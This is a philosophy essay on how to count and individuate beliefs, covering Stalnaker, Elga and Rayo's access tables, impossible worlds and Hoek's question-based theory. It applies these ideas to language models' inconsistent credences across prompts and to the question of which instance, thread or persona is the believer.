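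Stalnaker extends this to all of logic and mathematics. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang, 2023) explains his view that when someone seems not to know a necessary truth, what they really don't know is that a certain sentence expresses it. This is convincing in some cases. If I don't know the word "dodecahedron", I may say I'm not sure that a dodecahedron has 12 faces, and a dictionary would resolve my doubt.

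### Two names for one thing

Names cause a similar problem. "Hesperus" is an old name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star, and both are the planet Venus. On a popular theory, a name contributes only the thing it names to the proposition a sentence expresses, so "Hesperus is seen in the morning" and "Phosphorus is seen in the morning" express the same proposition. Yet an ancient astronomer could have bet on the second sentence and against the first.

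Chalmers's *Probability and Propositions* uses credences to make this objection precise. Utterson knows that Dr Jekyll has a property P. He also knows that schizophrenia affects 1 in 10 people with P, 1 in 5 people with another property Q, and 9 in 10 people with both. He then sees that Mr Hyde has Q. Jekyll is Hyde, but Utterson doesn't know this. If "Hyde has Q" and "Jekyll has Q" are the same proposition, Utterson has just learned that Jekyll has Q, and by the rules of probability he should raise his credence that Jekyll has schizophrenia from 0.1 to 0.9. But he clearly shouldn't, because he has no evidence that Jekyll and Hyde are the same man.

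Another of Chalmers's cases is based on real events. In the 1980s, somebody signing as Wanda Tinasky, supposedly a bag lady who lived under a bridge, wrote a series of witty letters to newspapers in northern California. Many people suspected the novelist Thomas Pynchon. In 1998 the English professor Don Foster compared the letters with the writings of an obscure poet called Tom Hawkins and found striking similarities. Chalmers supposes that Foster began with a credence of 0.5 in each man, and that the similarities had a probability of 0.99 if Tinasky was Hawkins and 0.01 if not. His credence in Hawkins should rise to

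$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.5}{0.99 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 0.5} = 0.99$$

But if "Tinasky is Hawkins" expresses the same proposition as "Hawkins is Hawkins", Foster should have been certain of it before he read anything. Chalmers ties these credences to bets by imagining someone answering each assertion with "Wanna bet?" Foster would have hesitated to bet at even odds that Tinasky is Hawkins, but not that Hawkins is Hawkins.

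The difference can also affect actions other than speech. Schwarz mentions Pierre, from a well-known puzzle, who lives in London but doesn't realise that it is the city he knew in France as "Londres". He tries to buy a ticket to London from a French travel agency in London. An observer who recorded only which city Pierre has beliefs about couldn't make sense of this.

I think these cases threaten a theory of names more than they threaten the argument from equivalence.

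 Foster's uncertainty is about who wrote the letters, and there are ordinary possible worlds in which Pynchon wrote them. Stalnaker's method, called *diagonalization*, uses those worlds. For each world, we ask what the sentence would mean there, and then whether it would be true there:

| What fixes the meaning | True if Hawkins wrote the letters? | True if Pynchon wrote them? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkins wrote them, so "Tinasky" names Hawkins | **Yes** | Yes |
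| Pynchon wrote them, so "Tinasky" names Pynchon | No | **No** |

Each row is a proposition that is either true in both worlds or false in both, so neither row fits a credence of 0.5. Foster is unsure about the diagonal, in bold, which is true in one world and false in the other. A ticket that pays a dollar if "Tinasky is Hawkins" is true pays only in the first world. It is a different option from a ticket on "Hawkins is Hawkins", so a choice can separate the two beliefs without appealing to wording. Fusco (2024), in *Diagonal decision theory*, applies the method to utilities as well as credences. Chalmers (2011), in *Frege's puzzle and the objects of credence*, reaches the related view that credences attach to sets of scenarios that are possible as far as the believer's reasoning can tell.

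Mahtani (2024), in *Precis of The Objects of Credence*, argues that the choice of names affects the whole of decision theory. Tom may have a high credence that George Orwell is a writer and a low credence that Eric Blair is, though they are one man. Distinctions like this, between claims that are true in the same worlds, are called *hyperintensional*. The states, outcomes and actions in a decision table also depend on how we describe them. Suppose you hold one of two envelopes, and one contains twice as much money as the other. If yours contains $M$, swapping seems to be worth $0.5 \times 2M + 0.5 \times 0.5M = 1.25M$, which is more than you have. But if we use $M$ for the sum in the other envelope, the same reasoning favours staying. The reasoning fails because "$M$" names a different sum depending on which envelope you have. If we call the smaller sum $x$ instead, both choices are worth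 $1.5x$.

Mahtani thinks every way of fitting such cases into the theory has difficulties. One problem with the diagonal approach is that two people who seem to disagree about one proposition may have credences in different propositions, because they use a name differently. The same problem would make it harder to compare beliefs across instances of a model. Still, the approach handles the cases of Foster and Pierre, who could not have learned what they were missing just by thinking, since Foster, for example, had to read the letters.

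### When the words are not the problem

Anyone can work out that 107 is prime without reading anything. Suppose the system refuses the bet because it isn't sure what "prime" means. We can instead offer a bet that no whole number from 2 to 106 divides the code. The system might refuse this too, even if it understands every word and can do any single division. Dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7 would settle it, because if any number in that range divided 107, one of these four would too. The remainders are 1, 2, 2 and 2. If the system does these divisions and then accepts the bet, it has changed its answer without learning what any word means.

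Schwarz tells a similar story about explaining to his 10-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits $a$ and $b$ is $10a + b$, which equals $9a + (a + b)$. Since $9a$ is always divisible by 3, only $a + b$ matters. His daughter already knew every step and what all the words meant. The explanation helped her put the steps together.

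Stalnaker saw this problem, and Bjerring and Tang quote his example of a system of logic whose axioms and rules he knows. What he knows about the sentences implies that every theorem in the system is true. If he knew everything that followed from his knowledge, he would recognise every theorem, but, he writes, "of course I know no such thing". To solve this, he adds that a mind can be divided into fragments, each with its own information. The reply about words therefore has to be combined with a second theory in exactly the cases where it seemed most useful.

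Hartry Field raises a different objection, which Bjerring and Tang also report. One person believes that they can trisect a 60-degree angle using only a compass and an unmarked ruler, and another believes that a certain map needs more than four colours. Both beliefs are mathematically impossible, so they are true in the same worlds, namely none. But the first person gets out a compass and the second coloured pencils. Field doubts that attitudes to sentences can explain this difference in behaviour.

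Part of it has a simpler explanation. The first person probably also expects that drawing certain arcs will produce lines that measure 20 degrees apart on a protractor, and the second expects every attempt with four pencils to leave two neighbours the same colour. Both expectations are about marks on paper, and they are true in different possible worlds. They explain the choice of tools, but not how the mathematical beliefs led to them.

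### Impossible worlds

Another response is to let the system give credence to worlds that couldn't exist, such as one where the code is 107 and 107 isn't prime. Suppose it gives this world a credence of 0.6, gives 0.3 to the code being 107 and prime, and gives the remaining 0.1 to codes that really aren't prime. The bet on 107 is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 80 cents, and the bet on a prime is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −40 cents, so the system is now right to accept the first and refuse the second. Choices can also separate equivalent beliefs, because the system can give credence to a world where the code is 107 but isn't the 28th prime.

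Adding impossible worlds keeps the mathematics of expected utility but makes the theory very permissive. For any two sentences, we can add a world where one is true and the other false, and then almost any pattern of choices fits some set of credences. The distinctions between sentences are built into the list of worlds. Someone who already distinguishes beliefs by their wording can use impossible worlds to represent them, but these worlds don't provide an independent reason to count two beliefs instead of one.

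Schwarz thinks they also misdescribe what goes wrong. He gives the example of making a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves, and asks what impossible situation he is supposed to have had in mind. Is it one where the opponent can't move their bishop, or one where the bishop isn't a threat? He knew that the bishop could move and what would follow, so he says the problem is "one of access, not ignorance". We can ask the same question about the code. In the world where 107 isn't prime, is it divisible by 3, or by 7? The system would reject either claim if we asked about it separately.

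It seems fair for a defender to say that nobody needs to imagine an impossible world in detail, and that such a world is only a device for recording what the system hasn't ruled out. But recording the refusal doesn't explain it or give us any reason to expect that a few divisions would change it.

Kipper and colleagues try to explain it by adding time to the theory. They describe a choice as a set of options with a deadline, and an agent as running a method that either picks an option in time or does nothing. Chip may have a method for testing whether a number is prime but be too slow to answer the question. On their account, two beliefs with the same content can differ in the situations where the believer must be able to act on them. Someone who believes that the code is on the list 101, 103, 107 and so on must quickly answer "yes" when asked about the list, while someone who believes that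 it is a three-digit prime must quickly answer "yes" when asked about primes.

This fits the cases well and keeps the idea that beliefs are dispositions, but it makes the task part of what distinguishes one belief from another. Kipper and colleagues let context determine which circumstances go with which belief, so two observers with different deadlines in mind could count Chip's beliefs differently.

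### When every offer comes in words

The person in the T-shirt shows what they think about the temperature without speaking, so we can tell their ignorance of Fahrenheit from ignorance of the weather. A chatbot has no such nonverbal behaviour, so we have to offer it bets in words, and it accepts them in words. Fusco points out that agents without language can't enter many kinds of bet, because nobody could describe the payoffs to them. So we can't study a chatbot's choices separately from its use of words.

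This makes the reply about words too easy to give. Whenever a model responds differently to two equivalent descriptions, someone could say it doesn't know they are equivalent. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave different probabilities for "at least 1,000 deaths" and for a toll that would "reach four figures", but it would be surprising if it didn't know what "four figures" means. The reply should count as an explanation only if the model also shows its ignorance elsewhere, for example by translating the phrase wrongly or misusing it when discussing house prices.

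It also predicts that if a model doesn't know a word, a definition in the prompt should remove the discrepancy. If the model hasn't done a calculation, a definition should make little difference, but room to reason should help. In the protein problem from Filbry and colleagues, Gemma-4-31B was given all the formulas but got the right probability only after working through the steps. That looks much more like Chip's problem than like ignorance of Fahrenheit. If neither a definition nor extra reasoning makes any difference, the model may have two unconnected habits of response.

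Tools help a little, because an agent that types 107 into a keypad has acted on the code without saying anything about it. We could also give the agent a program that opens a file only if the code is prime, and see whether it runs the program. The agent still has to read what the program does, but the instructions could be in English, German or computer code, and they needn't contain the word "prime".

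Variation of this kind is probably the best way to limit how many beliefs we count when we individuate them by wording. If every change of wording that affected a choice created a new belief, a model that reacted to a comma would have different beliefs with and without it. Suppose that a system refuses the bet whether we write "prime", the German "Primzahl" or "has no smaller divisors except 1", and accepts it whether we write "107" or "one hundred and seven". Its choices then follow a distinction that is finer than possible worlds but coarser than sentences. By Hoek's definition of an option, the refusals are still mistakes, but they follow a pattern, and we could predict the system's next bet better by attributing two beliefs to it than by attributing one.

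## Belief divided into fragments

Stalnaker knew the axioms of a system of logic without recognising all its theorems, and he explained this by dividing the mind into fragments. A *fragment* is a coherent body of information that guides an agent in some conditions and not in others. David Lewis had proposed the idea in 1982, using an example from his own life that Bjerring and Tang retell. Lewis used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

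No possible world makes all three beliefs true. If we model everything Lewis believed as one set of worlds, the set is therefore empty. Every proposition counts as true throughout an empty set, so Lewis would have believed everything. Dividing his beliefs into two fragments can avoid this result. One fragment could contain the beliefs that the street runs east to west and that the railway is parallel to it, and guide him when he walks into town. The other could contain the belief that the railway runs north to south, and guide him when he takes the train.

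Stalnaker wrote in 1984 that an agent "might, at the same time, be in two stable belief states". The agent has both all along, and which one it acts on depends on the situation. Hoek's proof is about beliefs like those of the delivery robot, which couldn't act on what it believed about the bakery and about the butcher without acting on the two together. The proof applies to agents who act on each belief in every choice, so it doesn't cover a fragmented agent, which acts on each belief only in certain conditions.

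### Why looser credences don't solve the problem

*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) turns this idea into a decision theory. It starts with an example in which Dr Watson has seconds to answer a very hard logic problem before Professor Moriarty's bomb goes off. The answer is on a nearby note, which Watson can look at with a tiny bit of effort. It is clearly reasonable for him to look. But standard decision theory assigns every logical truth a credence of 1, so it implies that Watson is already certain of the answer and that looking would waste effort.

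One could instead attach credences to sentences and let them break the rules of probability, so that Watson could have a low credence in the right answer. That alone would allow too much, since someone who understands "and" shouldn't be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. A natural compromise is to require agents to respect *obvious* entailments but not difficult ones. An agent respects the entailment from $A$ to $B$ if it has at least as much credence in $B$ as in $A$.

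Elga and Rayo prove that this compromise is impossible. Suppose that $A_1$ obviously entails $A_2$, which obviously entails $A_3$, and so on up to $A_n$. If $q(A)$ is an agent's credence in the sentence $A$, an agent who respects each step has

$$q(A_1) \le q(A_2) \le \dots \le q(A_n)$$

and therefore $q(A_1) \le q(A_n)$. But many long proofs are made of obvious steps and reach a conclusion that nobody could have seen from the start. An agent who respects every obvious step must respect the whole proof.

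The result depends on the agent respecting each step exactly. If an agent's credence dropped by 0.005 at each of 100 steps, it could fall from 0.9 to 0.4 without a noticeable mistake at any step. But this doesn't describe someone who is sure of the axioms and of every step they check, but hasn't reached the end.

Credences in sentences also cause problems for decision-making. If you press a piano key with the ring finger of your left hand, your act can be described as pressing the key with the second finger from the left or with the fourth from the right. An agent with incoherent credences might assign these two descriptions different expected utilities, and the theory would need a rule for deciding which description to use.

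### The crossword and the access table

Elga and Rayo's solution is to give an agent several sets of credences. Each set is coherent, assigns credences to sets of possible worlds, and guides the agent's choices in a different condition.

They imagine two people trying to fill in the four blanks before "MT" to make an English word. Both know the word "dreamt", can spell it, would use it correctly in an essay, and would say yes if asked whether it ends in "MT". Yet one fills in the missing letters and the other is stuck. Both people have the same information about the word, but the second can't access it for this purpose.

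An *access table* represents this by pairing each choice condition with the credences that guide choice in it. Here is part of one for the person who is stuck, with made-up numbers:

| Choice condition | Credence that "dreamt" is an English word with this spelling |
|---|---|
| Working on the puzzle with "dreamt" in mind | 0.99 |
| Working on the puzzle without "dreamt" in mind | 0.05 |

The agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, calculated from the credences in the row for its present condition. Suppose that filling in the right letters is worth 2, filling in wrong ones −1, and leaving the squares blank 0. In the first row, writing "DREA" has an expected utility of 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 1 = 1.97. In the second row, it has an expected utility of 0.05 × 2 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.85, so the person leaves the squares blank. An agent whose table has only one row follows the ordinary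 rule of maximising expected utility.

Elga and Rayo treat belief as a feature of the whole table and warn against reading beliefs straight off the rows. If a high credence in one row were enough for belief, the person who is stuck would believe both that "dreamt" is a word and that it isn't. If belief required a high credence in every row, they wouldn't believe that it is a word, which is also wrong. On their account, we should attribute a set of beliefs and desires to someone if it predicts roughly the same dispositions as their table does. The 0.05 helps to predict that the person leaves the squares blank, but it doesn't mean that they doubt "dreamt" is a word.

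The theory treats competence at logic in the same way. A competent agent has each obvious piece of logic available in the conditions where it is attending to the relevant sentences, but needn't have all of them available at once. In another example, Moriarty's associate offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true. The sentence has three parts, joined by "and":

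1. Either it is sunny and not windy, or it is sunny.
2. It is not both windy and sunny.
3. Either it is sunny and windy, or it is windy.

If Watson's credence in the whole sentence is 0.3 at first, the bet seems worth £25 (0.3 × £100 − £5). But he can think before deciding. When he attends to the first part, he sees that it is true exactly when the weather is sunny, and this information becomes available in every row of his table. He then works out that the third part is true exactly when the weather is windy, so the second part contradicts the other two. His credence drops to 0, the bet is now worth −£5, and he declines it. Elga and Rayo apply the same choice rule to the thinking itself, so Watson should attend to another part of the sentence if, by his current credences, doing so is worth the effort.

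### A table for a language model

For a language model, the rows of an access table can be kinds of prompt. Suppose a researcher gives a model the same weather forecast in hundreds of separate conversations and asks it to plan a garden party. Some of the prompts ask how to prepare for rain, and others ask how far the hosts can rely on a dry day. Hiring a marquee costs 3 units and getting rained on without one costs 5, so the model should hire one if its credence in rain is above 0.6. Its choices might fit this table:

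| Kind of prompt | Credence in rain | Expected loss without a marquee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions rain | 0.70 | 3.50 | Hire it |
| Mentions dry weather | 0.55 | 2.75 | Don't hire it |

The table has two rows, so two different states guide the model's choices. But both contain a credence in the same proposition, since "it will rain" and "it won't be dry" are true in the same worlds. The model therefore has two credences in rain, rather than one belief about rain and another about dryness, and the wording of the prompt determines which it uses.

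This way of counting is coarser than counting sentences. Prompts that mention rain, showers or wet weather would all share a row if they led to the same choices, and a comma that never affected a choice would not add a row. We can also use this method to choose among the three verdicts on the original rain example. If one row predicts the choices as well as two do, the model has one belief about rain. If two rows are needed, we have some reason to say it has two. If no table predicts better than a plain list of prompts and responses, it may have none.

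Some rows could be for reporting a belief and others for using it. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) mention that a competent cyclist typically begins a right turn by steering left. Most would say the opposite if asked how to turn. Similarly, a model's plans could fit one credence in rain while its answers to direct questions fit another.

The refused bet is harder to explain, because neither a credence of 0.70 nor one of 0.55 justifies refusing if losing a dollar matters as much as gaining one. We could add a third row for bets, with a credence of 0.4, but it would explain only that one refusal.

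### Whether the table explains anything

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, suspects that all fragments are like that third row. His example is Magellan, who believes that Apple Street runs north to south, that Banana Street runs east to west, and that the two are parallel. The fragmentation theorist predicts that Magellan will base his directions on a belief when its fragment is active. But "active" only means that the fragment is guiding what he does, so the prediction is circular and doesn't help us work out which directions he will give.

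Instead of dividing beliefs into fragments, we could find out which cues bring each belief to mind, as psychologists do for memory. For example, you might remember the capital of Oregon only if you see the letters "Sal". Norby thinks that once we know the cues, we no longer need the fragments. He also doubts that fragments match any division in the mind, because the cues differ from one memory to the next even within a single memory system.

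Egan (2021), who is broadly sympathetic to the theory, raises a related worry in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, “Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience”*. Whatever someone does, some way of pairing information with situations will fit their behaviour. Even more ways will fit if values can also differ between rows, as Elga and Rayo allow. In the marquee example, we could give both rows a credence of 0.70 and say that when the prompt mentions dry weather, the model counts getting rained on as a loss of 4 instead of 5. The expected loss without a marquee would then be 2.8, and the model would again not hire one.

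Elga and Rayo reply that the conditions should be fine enough to cover as many of the agent's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough for the table to describe those dispositions systematically. The rows needn't match parts of the mind, just as an ordinary credence of 1/3 in rain doesn't require a sentence in the head labelled "1/3".

Their example of a crime witness shows what a table can add. The witness confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups, but when working with a police artist confidently produces a sketch of a fat man with no beard. A second witness might pick beardless men and produce sketches of bearded ones. Both could be described as confused about the beard, or as believing both that there was one and that there wasn't. A table with two rows distinguishes the two witnesses and predicts whom each would pick from the next line-up.

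This reply is a good answer to Norby's claim that the cues alone explain the behaviour. Even if we know that a line-up will trigger a witness's memory, we can't predict whom the witness will choose unless we also know what the memory contains. It is weaker on how to strike the balance, since Elga and Rayo give no formula for it. Some philosophers limit the number of fragments by tying beliefs to questions instead of situations.

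With a language model, a researcher can check whether a table is systematic by building it from some prompts and testing it on others. Suppose there are 200 planning prompts, and a table has one row for each of the first 100. It fits those perfectly but predicts nothing about the rest. If a two-row table correctly predicts most of the other 100, it has captured a real pattern. The extra row for bets would be justified if its credence of 0.4 also predicted which odds the model would accept on rain in later conversations.

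Norby also objects that if beliefs can guide only some behaviour, it is hard to distinguish belief from acceptance. Suppose someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole their hat. You know the tooth isn't gold, but you act as though it is during that conversation to keep it moving. Language models constantly go along with claims in this way. A model writing a speech for a flat-earther would get a row in which the Earth is flat.

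Elga and Rayo's account of belief requires a table to predict enough of the dispositions that normally go with a belief. A model that says the Earth is flat in the speech, but treats it as round in almost every other condition, therefore doesn't count as believing that it is flat. But Elga and Rayo don't say how much a table must predict. If half of the planning prompts bring out a credence of 0.70 and half bring out 0.55, neither figure is a better candidate for the model's real credence.

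### Too much logic in one fragment

In a 2023 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Bjerring and Tang grant Stalnaker both his reply about words and his division of belief into fragments. Their objection concerns what happens inside a single fragment.

A fragment is a set of possible worlds, and every possible world is logically consistent and complete. Suppose that, in one fragment, a student knows three things:

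1. "It is raining" is true.
2. "If it is raining, the match is off" is true.
3. Whenever "A" and "If A, then B" are both true, "B" is true.

Then "The match is off" is also true in every world in the fragment, so the student knows that too. The same reasoning applies to every further step. A student who has a few premises and the rules of inference in one fragment therefore knows everything that follows from them by those rules, however long the proof.

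One reply is that nobody ever has the premises and the rules together in one fragment. But then we couldn't expect the student to draw even the simplest conclusion, and Elga and Rayo want ordinary people to be competent at simple logic. Another reply is that the student knows the rule in general but doesn't see that these two sentences are an instance of it. This does happen with complicated formulas, but Bjerring and Tang see no reason why it should happen to someone who fully understands both sentences.

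Elga and Rayo could appeal to attention, since they require an agent to see obvious connections only among the sentences it is attending to. Bjerring and Tang find this hard to apply. If a student is attending to "it is sunny", "it is windy" and the rule for "and", it is unclear why "it is windy, and it is sunny and windy" would be out of reach.

A defender might say that knowing a rule is also a feature of the whole table. The student applies the rule to each case, and no single row has to contain it in general form. Bjerring and Tang answer a similar suggestion by pointing out that students can also learn the general rule as a fact. This seems right, since first-year logic students often state such rules. If stating the rule means having it in the current row, the theory implies that they briefly know all its consequences for the premises in that row.

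The problem is easy to see in language models because a prompt can put all the premises and rules into one condition. In the protein problem, Gemma-4-31B had every formula it needed but got the answer right only after working through the steps. A row that contained the data and the formulas would already have contained the right answer. Using one row for immediate answers and another for answers after reasoning would record the improvement, but it wouldn't explain how the model could use the formulas in one condition and not the other.

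### Stored but hard to retrieve

Schwarz thinks fragments are a step in the right direction but too crude. In a typical case, he says, people can put together two or three of the relevant facts and act on the result, but not seven or eight. Dividing the facts among fragments doesn't capture this. Suppose someone knows eight facts and can combine any three of them, but no more. We would need a fragment for each of the 56 possible groups of three, and every fact would be in 21 of them, even though the facts are hardly separate in such a mind.

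He describes the general problem as retrieving information from a large store that holds it in many formats, and converting it to the format the task requires. The conversion may be too hard, or that part of the store may be badly indexed. Some of Elga and Rayo's own cases fit this description. They mention that computer hackers in the early 1980s prized reverse phone books, which listed people by number instead of by name. These books gave the hackers no new information, since ordinary phone books had the same entries in a different order.

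Another of their characters, Jack, can't name the person in apartment 23-H, but when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. This is much like the reversal curse in language models. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, the curse disappeared when models could choose from a list, which suggests a problem retrieving the fact rather than a second belief about it.

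An access table can record all of this because it can have separate rows for direct, reversed and multiple-choice questions. Elga and Rayo aim only to describe what information is available and when, and leave the mechanism to others. Schwarz wants a model of how agents store and retrieve information, although he admits there may not be a simple one.

How many beliefs we count should depend on why two rows differ. If they differ only because the model has trouble retrieving something, a hint or more time to reason should make them agree, as it did for Gemma's answers about the protein. But suppose a model reasoned at length about the same forecast and still planned for a 70% chance of rain in one set of conversations and 55% in another. Trouble with retrieval would then be a poor explanation, and it would be more reasonable to say that there are two beliefs.

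### One divided believer or several

Jack's access table describes one man, but the rows for the garden party came from separate conversations, so they could describe one believer with divided beliefs or several believers who disagree. Those rows predict the same choices in both cases.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers approaches this through *quasi-beliefs*. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as though it had the belief, whether or not it has any real mental states. Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs even to a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat, in a passage quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025). So we can ask who or what holds a chatbot's quasi-beliefs without deciding whether the chatbot has a mind.

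One candidate is the model itself, the mathematical function defined by its architecture and weights. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers rejects it partly because the function doesn't change during a conversation, and partly because its behaviour varies too much between contexts to fit any coherent character. The hardware is no better a candidate, because one conversation may run on a server in New York, then on others in Texas and California, and a single chip can process many conversations at once.

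That leaves the instance, which doesn't depend on where the computing happens. But some products switch models partway through a conversation, so Chalmers favours the *thread*, a series of instances, each of which inherits the conversation so far from the one before. Jonathan Birch draws the opposite conclusion, as Keeling and Street (2026) explain. He thinks that because several models can contribute to one conversation, no lasting mind can be identified with the character on the screen, which he regards as an illusion on the user's part.

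Beckmann and Butlin reply to both by looking at how the computation works. As a model processes each token, it stores intermediate results that it can use at later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction after the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 tokens). Some of the stored results resemble plans. Researchers found that when Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", it represented the word "rabbit" before starting the next line. Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by arguing that these links carry much more information than the written transcript. But a different model can't use the stored results. It has to reread the transcript and compute its own, and might choose "habit" instead. So Beckmann and Butlin think a change of model brings in a new mind, contrary to the thread view.

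They also consider *personas*, which are stable characters with broadly coherent beliefs and values. Examples include the helpful assistant and "Aura", Chalmers's name for a character that many users report meeting after long conversations and often believe to be conscious. To see how a persona persists, Beckmann and Butlin took an Aura conversation in Qwen 3 32B and edited the stored results for the model's own past responses, pushing them towards the assistant but leaving the transcript unchanged. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited one always called itself a "language model".

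If personas mark the boundaries between believers, there are two ways to count them. On the *instance-persona* view, a believer is a stretch of one conversation in which one persona is active. On the *model-persona* view, it is whatever in the model produces that persona, so Aura is the same believer in every conversation where she appears. The candidates give different numbers of believers in three simple cases:

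| Candidate | One model and persona, two conversations | One model and conversation, two personas | One conversation and persona, two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Instance | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Thread | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Instance-persona | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model-persona | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the first case, the garden party, if the believer is the model or the model-persona, its beliefs about rain are divided. On the other three views of what the believer is, two believers disagree about rain, and each is consistent.

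There is a good case for treating each persona as a separate believer if we want to predict behaviour. Knowing that a conversation has moved from the assistant to Aura helps us predict how it will continue, including what the system will say about its own mind. Beckmann and Butlin also cite evidence that a model's internal signal for whether a claim is true can depend on its persona. But *This Is So Claude!* (2026) cautions that finding an internal control for a trait, such as a tendency to flatter, doesn't show where one mind ends and another begins. A new persona also keeps access to everything stored earlier in the conversation, which is a reason to see a single believer whose character has changed. People usually see Phineas Gage this way, the railway worker who became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod went through his brain.

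Congdon objects that talk of quasi-beliefs isn't much use if one instruction can reverse them. When a user tells a model to play a villain, it immediately says the opposite of what it said before. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish such roles from personas. An assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, and in one study, models that played historical figures kept their internal representations of truth largely intact. Like the flat-earther's speech, this kind of role is a narrow condition that leaves most of the table unchanged.

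The model-persona view has a special difficulty with contradictions. Suppose one user convincingly tells Aura that something has happened, and another tells her something incompatible with it. On this view, a single mind then believes both. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times, because in both cases different experiences explain the different beliefs. This reply is reasonable when users tell Aura different things, but it doesn't help with the garden party, where every conversation contained the same forecast and only the wording changed.

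It may be more useful to ask whether a correction made in one setting carries over to others. If a friend points out that Magellan's beliefs about the streets conflict, he can change what he does when walking, taking the train and giving directions. Elga and Rayo's model of thinking assumes an extreme version of this, in which each new piece of logic reaches every row. Egan finds that too demanding, since someone can grasp a point in one setting and miss it in another. People still carry over a good deal, whereas showing a chatbot that its figures for rain and for a dry day conflict normally doesn't change its other conversations.

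This favours treating separate conversations as separate believers, at least when they share no memory. Researchers can reduce the differences between these believers by copying a conversation and asking each copy a different question, since the copies have the same history up to that point. An agent that writes the correction in a file and reads it at the start of every later session is more like Magellan. Its sessions can correct one another, so if its figures for rain still conflict, the case for calling it one divided believer is stronger.

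## Beliefs as answers to questions

An access table lists the conditions in which each piece of information guides an agent, but what the agent believes doesn't determine those conditions. Hoek links the two more closely. On his theory, every belief answers a particular question and guides a choice only if the choice raises that question. For example, deciding how many eggs to buy for a carbonara for four raises the question of how many eggs the dish needs.

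His main example is a woman called Juliet, who comes home to a note about a phone call. The caller sounded upset but left no name, and she can read only the last four digits of his number, 6300. She recognises them as Romeo's and goes to his house. When nobody answers the door, she runs to a phone booth, dials 212-529, and realises she can't remember the last four digits.

Juliet acts on the fact that Romeo's number ends in 6300 when she is at home but not when she is in the booth, so it is hard to say whether she believes it. Hoek distinguishes two beliefs and says Juliet has only one of them. She can answer "Whose number ends in 6300?" but not "What are the last four digits of Romeo's number?" The two answers are true in the same possible worlds, so a theory that distinguishes beliefs only by those worlds would treat them as one belief.

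Stalnaker considered tying beliefs to questions in 1991 but quickly gave up the idea. He could see how it would work for "people who staff information booths", but not for agents who do more than answer questions. Hoek therefore has to explain how a choice can raise a question when nobody asks one.

### When a choice raises a question

Hoek models a question as a *partition*, which divides the possible worlds into cells, with every world in exactly one cell. Two worlds share a cell if the question has the same complete answer in both. "What month is it?" has 12 cells and "What is the date?" has 366, ignoring the year. An answer is a set of cells. "It's July" is a partial answer to the date question, made up of 31 of its cells. The content of a belief is a pair, written $A^Q$, of a question $Q$ and an answer $A$ to it.

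A decision raises a question if a complete answer would settle how good every option is. More exactly, each option $a$ must have the same utility throughout each cell $q$ of the question:

$$a(w) = a(v) \quad \text{for all worlds } w, v \in q$$

Hoek borrows an example from Richard Jeffrey about which wine to take to a dinner:

| | Chicken | Beef | Herring |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1 | −1 | 1 |
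| Red | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Rosé | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

The columns are the cells of the question "What's for dinner?", so the decision raises that question. It doesn't raise "Who else is coming?", because the same guests might be having chicken or beef.

Under the revised principle linking belief to action, someone who believes $A^Q$ is disposed, in any decision that raises $Q$, never to choose an option if another is better in every world where $A$ is true. For example, a guest who believes that dinner is chicken or herring won't bring red wine, because white is better with both. The older principle applied the same rule to all decisions, whatever questions they raised. Hoek combines the revised principle with his Duck Principle, by which, roughly, an agent who has the dispositions that go with a belief has that belief.

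Suppose Juliet can win a prize by naming somebody whose number ends in 6300. The last four digits of Romeo's number don't settle whether naming Paris would win, so this choice doesn't raise the question of what those digits are. Suppose instead that she can win by dialling the last four digits of Romeo's number. If Romeo isn't on a list of everyone whose number ends in 6300, the list doesn't settle whether dialling 4812 would win, so this choice doesn't raise the question of whose number ends in 6300. Juliet can therefore name Romeo but fail to dial 6300 without breaking the principle.

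The prizes avoid a problem with the original story. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal point out in *Idle Questions* (2024) that visiting Romeo is worthwhile only if he was the caller, and that someone else's number could also end in 6300.

Hoek's theory can separate beliefs that the older principle cannot. Unlike the bets on 107 and on the 28th prime, Juliet's two choices have different payoffs in some worlds. Under his theory, equivalent beliefs can therefore lead to different choices even when we describe the choices only by their payoffs.

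### How the answers fit together

Every complete answer to the date question also gives the month, so Hoek calls the month question *part* of the date question. If knowing the month is enough to determine how good every option is, knowing the date is too. A decision that raises a question therefore also raises every question that divides the possible worlds more finely.

Suppose Abby believes that it is 5 July, as an answer to "What is the date?" She must act on this belief in every decision that raises the date question, including those that depend only on the month. In those decisions, she will avoid everything that believing it is July would make her avoid, so by the Duck Principle she also believes that it is July. By the same reasoning, someone who believes an answer to a question also believes whatever that answer implies about the question's parts (the *parthood rule*).

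Another rule, the *conjunction rule*, is that a person's view on a question must include any view they have on one of its parts. In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* (2024), Hoek gives the example of someone who is unsure whether Beth lives at 22 Broad Street or 22 High Street. That person must also be unsure which street she lives on, because being sure of the street would settle the address.

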